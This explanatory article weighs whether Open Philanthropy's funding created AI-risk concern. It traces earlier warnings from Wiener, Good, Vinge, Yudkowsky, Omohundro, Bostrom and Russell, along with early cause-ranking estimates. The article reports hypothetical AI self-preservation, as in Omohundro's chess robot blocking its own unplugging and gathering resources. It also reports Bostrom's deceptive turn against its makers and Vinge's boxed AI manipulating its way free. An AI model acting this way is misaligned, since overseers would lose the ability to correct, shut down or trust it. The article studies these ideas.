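# AI risk convictions formed outside or against Open Philanthropy's funding

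## What is the claim about Open Philanthropy's money, and what would count against it?

AI risk here means the risk that advanced artificial intelligence kills or permanently disempowers humanity. A small circle of writers and researchers worried about it for years before the general public did. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic that September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, posted about his resignation. Millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

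In its general form, the funding claim made by some critics is that Open Philanthropy's money explains why so many people fear advanced AI, or why that fear ranks so high among the concerns of effective altruists. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaker that mostly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, pays for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends.

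Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Academics in Oxford coined the name in 2011, and the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched the Centre for Effective Altruism with two colleagues in February 2012. The movement's members rank causes that most donors never compare, such as malaria, factory farming and AI. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) listed the criteria it uses to do this: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much further progress philanthropic money could buy).

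A cause ranking is therefore a judgment about where to spend the next dollar, which is different from a belief about danger. Someone can think that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still rank it below malaria because she sees no useful way to spend the money on it. Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, once held a milder version of this position. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he recalled that he was always glad his colleagues worked on AI, but at first doubted that the work was as important or tractable as they thought.

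### The funder's dates and size

One way a view can be independent of a funder is to predate it, but Open Philanthropy has several possible starting dates. Moskovitz and Tuna started Good Ventures in 2011. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) dates the grantmaker's launch to the same year, under the name GiveWell Labs. It was a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, according to the Wikipedia article *Coefficient Giving*, and separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

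Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the AI work began in 2015 and became a priority area a year later. For AI risk, 2015 seems the right cutoff, since the funder had no AI grants to offer before then. A stricter critic could insist on 2011, arguing that the hope of a rich couple's money can influence people before any of it arrives.

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's cumulative AI grants at $330 million by 2023. It gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, and the estimate for 2026 is about $1 billion. That estimate could be too high, because Berger warned in March 2026 that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. But Smith reported that by September the organization was on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes, about twice the 2025 total.

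The next largest funders are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, and Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Schmidt Sciences spends Eric and Wendy Schmidt's money.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
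|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |

These are rough estimates, and they leave out what AI companies and governments spend on safety themselves. Taken at face value, they give Coefficient Giving about three quarters of the table's total in 2025 and a little under 60% in 2026. The organization does not dispute the general picture. In Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it called itself and Good Ventures "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. (It also estimated that climate philanthropy is about 20 times as large as the whole AI safety field.)

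Its share may fall further. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has gone public since mid-October. KQED reports in *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Some of that could go through Coefficient Giving, which Smith calls a favorite of Anthropic executives.

The timing of the grants is evidence against the simplest version of the claim. The funder gave more to AI safety in 2025 than in all the years up to 2023, so most of its money came after the burst of public alarm that followed ChatGPT, and any effect it had on opinion before then came from the smaller sum. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a few million dollars could have had a large effect in a field with almost no other money.

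### Who makes the claim, and on what evidence

The most detailed reporting is about Washington. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) traced the salaries of AI fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. It had also given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, almost all of the center's funding. In the spring of 2023, it gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI and $10 million for work on biosecurity. The Center for AI Safety had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy a few months before May 2023, when many AI scientists and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk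 that the center organized.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Open Philanthropy was "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding". He and Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that this would draw attention away from harms caused by systems already in use, such as bias and misinformation.

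Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that it had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its AI policy grantees did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also promised ideological diversity there and did not require any particular worldview.

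These records show who paid whom, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone came to believe something new. Politico's closest example is Senator Mitt Romney, who said that testimony from witnesses including Jeff Alstott of RAND, which had received Open Philanthropy grants, "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". But "underscored" suggests that Romney was already afraid, and RAND denied that the grants had any bearing on its recommendations.

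Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has tried to add up funding for the whole field. Her 2023 tallies came to $500 million and $883 million. She then argued in a post on X that both had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and that the true totals were nearer $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. This is how the figure of "more than $1 billion" entered the debate. It is a poor measure of Open Philanthropy's contribution because the $665 million came from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and other parts came from Tallinn and from Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX.

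Weiss-Blatt called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest of these donors, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). The estimates for 2025 support her claim.

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI and crypto adviser, drew on her research in November 2025 and went further than she had. Roytburg reported that he blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money". His evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with only 39% of Americans.

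The poll is weak evidence for the claim. China and the United States differ in many ways besides the presence of Open Philanthropy grantees, and the question was about harms in general. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. If he is right, those worries account for most of the distrust that Sacks wants to explain.

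The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* extended the claim to journalism, noting that the Tarbell Center, which runs the fellowship, names Open Philanthropy as its largest donor. A 2026 report by the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, put Coefficient Giving at the center of a network that had spent $5.9 billion, but its figure for candidates, political groups and AI safety organizations was $611 million. The blog Pixel Envy called the *New York Post*'s account of the report deceptive.

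Open Philanthropy told Fortune that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognize. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) rejects the idea that the funder opposes AI development. Berger and Oehlsen add that it pays people who disagree with it. They mention an essay contest on AI risk in which the top prize went to a paper that strongly challenged the funder's thinking. They also mention two studies by groups it had funded, which pointed in opposite directions on whether language models help people make biological weapons.

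This is decent evidence that the funder does not pay for particular conclusions. But it also takes a good deal of credit for the field. In the renaming announcement, it said that from 2015 it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". Coefficient Giving granted $36 million to the nonprofit Redwood Research in November 2025. When Smith asked whether safety infrastructure such as Redwood would exist without philanthropy, Berger said that it clearly would not. If the funder did jumpstart the field, it probably had some influence on what the field's members think.

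### Three versions of the claim

Much of the argument goes in circles because "the money explains it" can mean at least three things, and different evidence counts against each.

The strongest version of the claim is that the money created the belief, and that without it far fewer people would think AI might kill everyone. Sacks says something like this about the public. Venkatasubramanian comes near it when he says that reaching students early is smart because their viewpoints "get locked in place for a long time". A believer whom the money could not have reached is direct evidence against this version. One such person is enough to refute the crude form, that nobody would believe this without being paid. The form worth debating is that far fewer people would believe it, so it matters how many independent believers there are and whether they reached their views independently of one another.

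On the selection version of the claim, the funder need not have changed anyone's mind. It gave salaries, fellowships and seats at Senate hearings to people who were already convinced of AI risk, while people with other worries went without. Most of what Politico documented fits this version best, as does Weiss-Blatt's description of the movement as "top down". Early believers are not evidence against selection, because it depends on there being people to select. If researchers in places the money never reached turned out to be about as worried as researchers in places it did, that would count against selection, because the funder could not have tilted the field by much.

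In the ranking version of the claim, which concerns only effective altruism, Open Philanthropy's money lifted AI above global poverty and animal welfare in the movement's order of causes. The dates look suggestive, because in 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority and 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organization, declared AI the world's most pressing problem. 80,000 Hours has since named Open Philanthropy as its largest financial supporter, though a funder may back an organization because the two already agree. Evidence against this version would have to include people who put AI first, ahead of malaria, for reasons that owed nothing to the funder. Exa­mples of people who independently believed AI was dangerous would not be enough.

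Weiss-Blatt has supplied some of the evidence against the claim. In her Techdirt essay, *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she argues that the movement's leaders had cared most about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival, including AI) from the start and had used malaria nets to attract recruits, so the apparent turn to AI in 2016 was not a real change. She quotes MacAskill writing in 2012 that, for anyone who takes the arguments seriously, existential risk "dwarfed" poverty relief.

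If she is right, the creation claim is false for the leaders, and the ranking claim could still hold mainly for the ordinary members who followed them. Her quotations need some care, because she chose them to prove concealment and several are about existential risk in general. Still, although she produced the best-known tallies, she has also collected some of the better evidence that the conviction came before the money.

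### The independence reply and its four tests

Defenders answer that many people hold the conviction for reasons that nobody can trace to Open Philanthropy. The strongest version of their reply is that even if the funder had never given a dollar, the belief would still be held by people who wrote about AI risk before 2015, scientists with secure posts who had reputations to lose and no need of a grant, donors who spent their own fortunes, and campaigners who regard the funder as part of the problem. They argue that if people keep reaching the belief without the money, the money is a doubtful explanation even where it is present, and the critics have to deal with the arguments.

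Short versions of this are common. Adelstein gave one when he told Roytburg that even AI developers see a few percent chance that the technology causes human extinction. He added that the agreement of some wealthy people is no argument against a risk. That is true, but it doesn't address the funding claim, which is about where the belief came from rather than whether it is correct.

Berger and Oehlsen also cited the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as signs of wider concern. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are weaker evidence because of their companies' ties to Open Philanthropy. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. It also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once shared a home with Holden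 Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy and had himself begun as a skeptic about AI risk. Nobody seems to have answered the claim in full by going through the believers one at a time and checking each person's dates, income and influences.

Such a check needs a clear meaning for "independent", and there are four that people tend to run together:

- Independent in time: the person held the conviction before the funder acted on AI, which in most cases means before 2015.
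- Independent in money: the funder has not paid the person, whether directly or through an employer that depends on its grants. How much indirect money is too much is a matter of judgment.
- Independent in ideas: the people and texts that persuaded the person did not themselves depend on the funder. This is the hardest to verify, because it often rests on what people remember about their own change of mind.
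- Independent in stance: the person opposes the funder's policy, for example by demanding a halt to AI development that the funder does not support.

Passing one of these tests is little evidence of passing the others. Marta, an invented software engineer, first hears about AI risk in 2021, on a course that Open Philanthropy pays for, and the course persuades her. She keeps her job at a bank and never applies for a grant. By 2024 she is protesting outside OpenAI's office and denouncing Open Philanthropy for the $30 million. Marta is independent in money and in stance, and a journalist who met her there would probably take her for a counterexample. But she fails on time and on ideas. Open Philanthropy's money reached her through her teacher, so her case is not evidence against creation.

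Suppose instead that Marta had read the arguments on a blog in 2009, believed them ever since, and accepted a grant in 2022 to work on them full-time. She now fails on money but passes on time and ideas. Her case is much better evidence against the claim that funding created the belief than that of the woman with the placard, though critics would be quick to dismiss her as a paid believer. She is also the kind of person a funder would pick if it chose people who already believed.

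## Who warned about AI before Open Philanthropy existed?

In 1863, about 150 years before Open Philanthropy existed, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the world and urged his readers to destroy every one of them. Even if that counts as a warning about AI, it is weak evidence of today's conviction, because science fiction has featured rebellious machines for generations. The modern worry is specifically that a very capable system may pursue goals that differ from ours, and that we may be unable to correct or stop it. An early writer who worked that out is much better evidence that people could reach the view without Open Philanthropy.

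*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) contains a timeline of such ideas up to 1993, starting with Butler. Muehlhauser had a stake in the subject, since he then ran the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) and later joined Open Philanthropy. When a reader asked why anyone should bother with this history, he answered that it could help predict how often people reach conclusions about AI risk independently.

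### Warnings from 1951 to 2000

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, told a BBC radio audience that thinking machines would soon outstrip our "feeble powers". Because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, he said, we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He did not explain what the machines would want, and it is hard to know how seriously he meant the prediction. According to the scholarly article *Irony with a Point*, he was thinking of intellectual listeners who feared for their own jobs.

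Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that we may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, when criticism is useless. He reasoned that machines work much faster than people and can go beyond their designers. Checkers programs could already beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Even with an off switch, we might not know when to use it. Wiener compared us to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand because he does not know where his limbs are.

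His other argument was that a machine's programmed goal might differ from what people want. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could make enough unsalable bottles to bankrupt its owner before he noticed. A machine that learned from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. Wiener concluded that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

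Wiener's warning is very close to today's concern. The main difference is that his machines act too fast for us to intervene, but have no reason of their own to stop us from interfering. Most later believers probably did not learn the argument from him. Muehlhauser's timeline does not list his article, and a post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, describes a striking overlap between the article and the site's own discussions.

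I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing, wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine could design a better one, which would set off an "explosion". He said the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

Most people quote Good's 1965 paper instead, which is much more hopeful. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would be the last invention we need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat complains that writers usually leave out this condition, along with the paper's opening sentence, where Good wrote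 that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The organism.earth page *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes the opening sentence but not the condition.

Good's later writings are better evidence of alarm. In 1970 he wrote that switching off the power might not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators, have them paid well, and eventually replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the problem. Barrat found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should now read "extinction". He thought international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

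Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his own idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He doubted that anyone could confine it. He compared its situation to being locked in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He also thought laws against building such machines would fail, because each advance gives an advantage to whoever makes it first.

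Vinge named human extinction as one possible result. He said much less about why the machines would cause it, beyond noting that they would not be humanity's tools, just as humans are not the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, is the easiest of these people to trace because he named his influences. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his anxiety to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and left with part of Kurzweil's next book. A passage in it by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, disturbed him, as did a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected superior robots to price humans out of the necessities of life, much as North American mammals had displaced South America's marsupials.

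Open Philanthropy had no part in any of those influences, and Joy did not need a grant. But AI was only part of his subject. He feared robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines because all of them could copy themselves. Brown and Duguid replied that futurists of the 1950s had wrongly predicted a small nuclear plant in every home.

### Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom

After 2000, the argument about goals became much more precise. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, when he still wanted to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that humanity's future depended on whether such a system was "Friendly", meaning that its actions benefited humans and did not harm them. He wrote that designers could not rely on the system staying stupid or holding false beliefs, since it might improve far past the human level,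 and that they should not assume they could constrain it by force.

Yudkowsky discussed an example that is still in use. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and it turns the solar system into computing equipment, killing everyone in the process. Yudkowsky attributed this story to a skeptic and answered hopefully that an AI which fully understood how people judge friendliness might avoid the mistake.

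In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky recalled looking back in late 2002 at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and realizing that it could have killed everyone. He had grown up loving technology, and giving up his plan meant losing status among colleagues who respected people with code to write. This is decent evidence that he was not telling an audience what it wanted to hear. But the account is his own, written six years later, when his institute was raising money to deal with the danger.

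Wiener's argument did not explain why a machine would resist us. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro addressed that question in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which he put online in November 2007. He argued that AI systems with harmless goals will not necessarily be harmless. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute version, uses the example of a robot that only wants to play chess.

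The argument begins with a theorem from economics. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off. To avoid all such losses, an agent must act as if it gives each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to find and remove its own inconsistencies, and so become this kind of agent.

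Suppose the chess robot expects to win 100 more games if it keeps running and none if someone unplugs it. If the chance of being unplugged is 50%, it expects 50 wins. Blocking the door might cut that chance to 10%, which raises the expected wins to 90, so the robot blocks the door even if it has no fear of death or dislike of people. It also has reason to acquire more computers, energy and matter, which make almost any goal easier to reach, and to protect its goal, since it would win fewer games if it stopped caring about chess.

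This is nearly all of today's argument. Its weakest step is probably the claim that real systems will turn into consistent maximizers. The theorem shows what inconsistent agents stand to lose, but not that any given AI will notice the loss and repair itself. Omohundro also admitted exceptions. For example, an agent might add revenge to its goals so that a rival would believe its threats.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already included "badly programmed superintelligence" in a long list of threats to humanity's survival in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, alongside nuclear war and the misuse of nanotechnology. He imagined people giving a machine the wrong goal by mistake. In his example, which closely resembles Yudkowsky's, a system told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculator.

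Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combined earlier arguments about AI risk. He argued that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. He adopted Omohundro's point that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. He added that a system with bad goals would have reason to behave well while it was weak and turn on its makers once they could no longer stop it. The book is too late for the strict 2011 cutoff, but its main arguments all predate 2011.

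### Stuart Russell and the Puerto Rico conference

Stuart Russell is the most useful case, because he was an established AI researcher with no obvious reason to want to conclude that AI was dangerous. He and Peter Norvig wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The first edition, in 1995, had a section near the end called "What if we do succeed?" The question alone doesn't show that he was alarmed, and for years he did little about it in public. By the third edition, in 2010, the book covered the danger in more detail, including a version of the Riemann story that it credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

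Russell decided in 2013 that AI risk was possibly the most important question facing humanity, according to his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In May 2014, he, Stephen Hawking, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in a newspaper article that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last.

That November he gave a short version of the argument on the website Edge, which put Wiener's worry about purposes in terms of optimization. When a system optimizes something that depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values, and if we care about one of those, we may hate the result. For example, a self-driving car instructed only to arrive quickly might drive in a way that injures its passengers.

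In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought Russell and several dozen others to a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The institute was less than a year old, and its founders included Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn. Among the guests were Elon Musk, the three founders of DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), and Ilya Sutskever, who would co-found OpenAI later that year. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Vinge attended, as did senior academics with no history in that circle, such as Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell, Francesca Rossi and Richard Sutton.

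Not everyone at the meeting was a believer. The economist Robin Hanson, who attended, had argued for years against Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden intelligence explosion. Thousands of people signed the open letter that came out of the meeting, but it called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction, so a researcher who worried only about unreliable software could comfortably sign it.

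Still, the order of events around the conference seems important, because Open Philanthropy was then following other people into the field. Musk pledged $10 million for safety research within days of the conference. Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy had attended, and in August 2015 Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million to the research program that Musk's gift had started.

A year later, in August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Russell. In *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), it explained that it chose him because he seemed more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, likewise described him as an increasingly strong advocate of AI safety in the years before the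 center opened.

Russell therefore passes on timing, at least if the cutoff is 2015, and probably on ideas, since the arguments he drew on were older than Open Philanthropy. He plainly fails on money. Open Philanthropy recommended a renewal of $11,955,246 in 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. That brings the two grants to about $17.5 million.

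Without Open Philanthropy's first grant, Russell would have gone on worrying about AI and doing some research, though perhaps with a handful of students and no center. He already had about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, and $280,000 from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million. But Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce such a center without substantial new funding, and it knew of no other likely donor in the near future.

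Open Philanthropy said openly that it expected the center to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety, so that more of them would work on it. The grant did not shape Russell's own belief, but it may have shaped the beliefs of students who came to Berkeley afterward. Russell influenced students and, later, Yoshua Bengio.

### How common was the view by 2014?

Nobody seems to have counted how many people took AI risk seriously then, but there were clearly few. In a 2011 survey of LessWrong's readers, probably the most sympathetic large audience anywhere, 180 of 1,090 people picked unfriendly AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe that would kill most of humanity this century. Slightly more picked an engineered pandemic. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Singularity Institute's short case for taking the danger seriously, traced the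 idea back to Good's 1965 paper. Yudkowsky, Salamon and four colleagues wrote it around 2010, and three of the six were visiting fellows.

The few people who were worried disagreed with each other. Yudkowsky predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be unworkable, and Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) later faulted the Singularity Institute (SIAI) for ignoring politics.

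Most AI researchers who considered the matter were unconvinced. In 2008 and 2009 the field's main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, convened a panel on long-term futures under Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. Its members reported overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control, but recommended more research. (Selman later became a collaborator at Russell's center.) Outsiders could be harsher. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a journalist who had interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 listed Yudkowsky's beliefs, along with the resurrection of Jesus, among the things he found "preposterous".

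In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked several groups how human-level machine intelligence would turn out in the long run. Among the 100 most cited AI researchers, 29 replied, and on average they put 8% on an outcome as bad as an existential catastrophe. The figure was 24% among people who had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. With so few replies, people who shared the worry are likely overrepresented, and writing a number on a form takes little conviction. But 8% is close to what AI researchers have said in later surveys, which suggests that some of the concern existed before anyone paid to encourage it.

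Wiener, Good (in his later years), Yudkowsky and Omohundro had set out nearly every part of the argument for AI risk before Moskovitz and Tuna had a foundation, so critics who say Open Philanthropy invented the idea are wrong.

These early warnings do little to weaken the more careful claim that far fewer people would believe in AI risk without Open Philanthropy's funding. Suppose that 1,000 people held the view in 2014 and a million hold it now. Studying the first 1,000 would teach us almost nothing about how the other 999,000 came to agree with them. Critics can also use the early record to support their case. Wiener's article appeared in one of the world's best-known scientific journals but didn't persuade the field for half a century, so the quality of the argument can't be the whole explanation for its later success.

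The best evidence that concern about AI was already spreading quickly without Open Philanthropy's help comes from 2014 and the first weeks of 2015, before the funder had made a single AI grant. In that period, Bostrom's book found a wide audience, Hawking and Musk issued public warnings, Russell spoke out, and the heads of DeepMind went to Puerto Rico. From August 2015 onward, AI systems and the funder's grants grew together, so dates alone cannot separate their effects.

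## Did the funder persuade the believers, or the believers the funder?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and later led Open Philanthropy, believed in June 2010 that AI carried enormous risks, and he thought it a shame that so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong choice for donors. He gave both opinions in a short GiveWell post, *Singularity Summit* (2010), because readers kept asking him about the Institute.

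The two opinions are consistent, since a cause ranking also depends on what a donation can achieve. Wiener and Good therefore provide little evidence against the ranking version of the funding claim, because neither compared AI with other places to donate. A few people did make numerical comparisons of this kind before 2015.

### The case for putting extinction first

Bostrom (2003) began *Astronomical Waste* by estimating how many potential lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He took it to contain about ten trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, about 10²³ people could live there at once. A century has roughly 3 billion seconds, so if a life lasts about a century, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. With simulated minds instead of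 biological ones, his estimate was about 10²⁹ lives per second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this argument seems to favor building technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled future would last 1 billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Nobody can realistically change the date of settlement by more than a few decades. He therefore told utilitarians to "minimize existential risk".

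The argument depends heavily on counting people who would otherwise never exist. Bostrom admitted that someone who cares only about people who are alive or will be born anyway might see extinction as taking about 40 years from each of 6 billion lives. That would be a huge disaster, but it would be comparable to poverty and disease and would not automatically take priority. The argument also applies to every threat to humanity's survival, so a reader who puts AI first must also believe that AI is the largest of these threats or the one where money achieves the most.

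A British Academy award supported Bostrom's work on the essay, eight years before Good Ventures existed. The essay's readers included people with money to give. Peter (2007) praised it in *Astronomical Waste*, a post on a stock market speculator's blog. He summarized it as saying that almost anyone who isn't completely selfish or parochial should give mainly to prevent extinction, which is a much stronger claim than Bostrom had made.

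In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argued that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth as much as saving 100 million lives, even on his most conservative assumptions, which put the size of the future at 10¹⁶ lives or more. Moskovitz and Tuna had their foundation by then, but Bostrom had held this position for a decade.

### Eight lives per dollar

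Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, applied the reasoning directly to AI in October 2009. She gave the first and last talks at that year's Singularity Summit, a conference run by the Institute. The two talks show the difference between calling AI dangerous and ranking it against other problems. In the first, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, she argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would kill everyone and that a controlled one could save us. She called the problem difficult but worth attention, and did not compare it with any other.

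In her closing talk, she put the risk from AI at 7% and the number of lives at stake at about 7 billion, according to The New Atlantis (2009), whose reporter attended. She then estimated that $100 of funding would save about 800 lives, or eight per dollar.

A 7% chance of extinction in a population of 7 billion gives an expected loss of 490 million lives. To save eight of them, a dollar has to lower the probability of extinction by 8 divided by 7 billion, or a little more than one in a billion. The Singularity Institute's whole budget for 2009 was $541,080. At Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar, a second budget of that size would save about 4.3 million lives in expectation by cutting the risk from 7% to about 6.94%.

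This makes the estimate sound much less wild. It also shows where the guesswork is, since nobody could measure how much half a million dollars of research changed the odds. But AI would still have come out ahead even if Salamon had overstated the effect of the money a thousandfold. GiveWell was saying at the time that VillageReach, one of its recommended charities, could probably save a life for under $1,000. Salamon's figure comes to 12.5 cents per life, which is 8,000 times cheaper.

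Critics saw that as a reason for suspicion. In the comments on the Singularity Institute's *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), one reader wrote that believing sketchy arguments with extreme conclusions is a bad policy because so many of them turn out to be wrong. He guessed that even unlimited funding could reduce the total risk to humanity by only about one percentage point. Another commenter calculated from this estimate that doubling the Institute's budget for a year would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting extinction, and did not find that obviously crazy.

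Salamon was also raising money for her own employer. She told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, but then said the bargain seemed robust. She later lowered her estimate, though she still thought it high, and said she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

Whatever the estimate is worth, it is good evidence of when people were making these comparisons. One reader in that 2011 discussion doubted that the Institute could beat malaria nets. Someone answered that he was confusing the choice between extinction risks and nearer problems with the choice of organization. He agreed and said he would have to reconsider how he approached philanthropy. People were weighing AI against malaria as uses for their own savings four years before Open Philanthropy made an AI grant. There were not many of them, and most had learned the argument from the Institute or its friends,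 but some people did put AI first before a rich funder did.

### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky knew these arguments well. He first came across them in 2007 through Michael Vassar, who later became the Institute's president, and Carl Shulman, a researcher in the same circle. They also pointed him to Bostrom's essay. When he tried that kind of reasoning on friends, they generally found it crazy but hard to refute.

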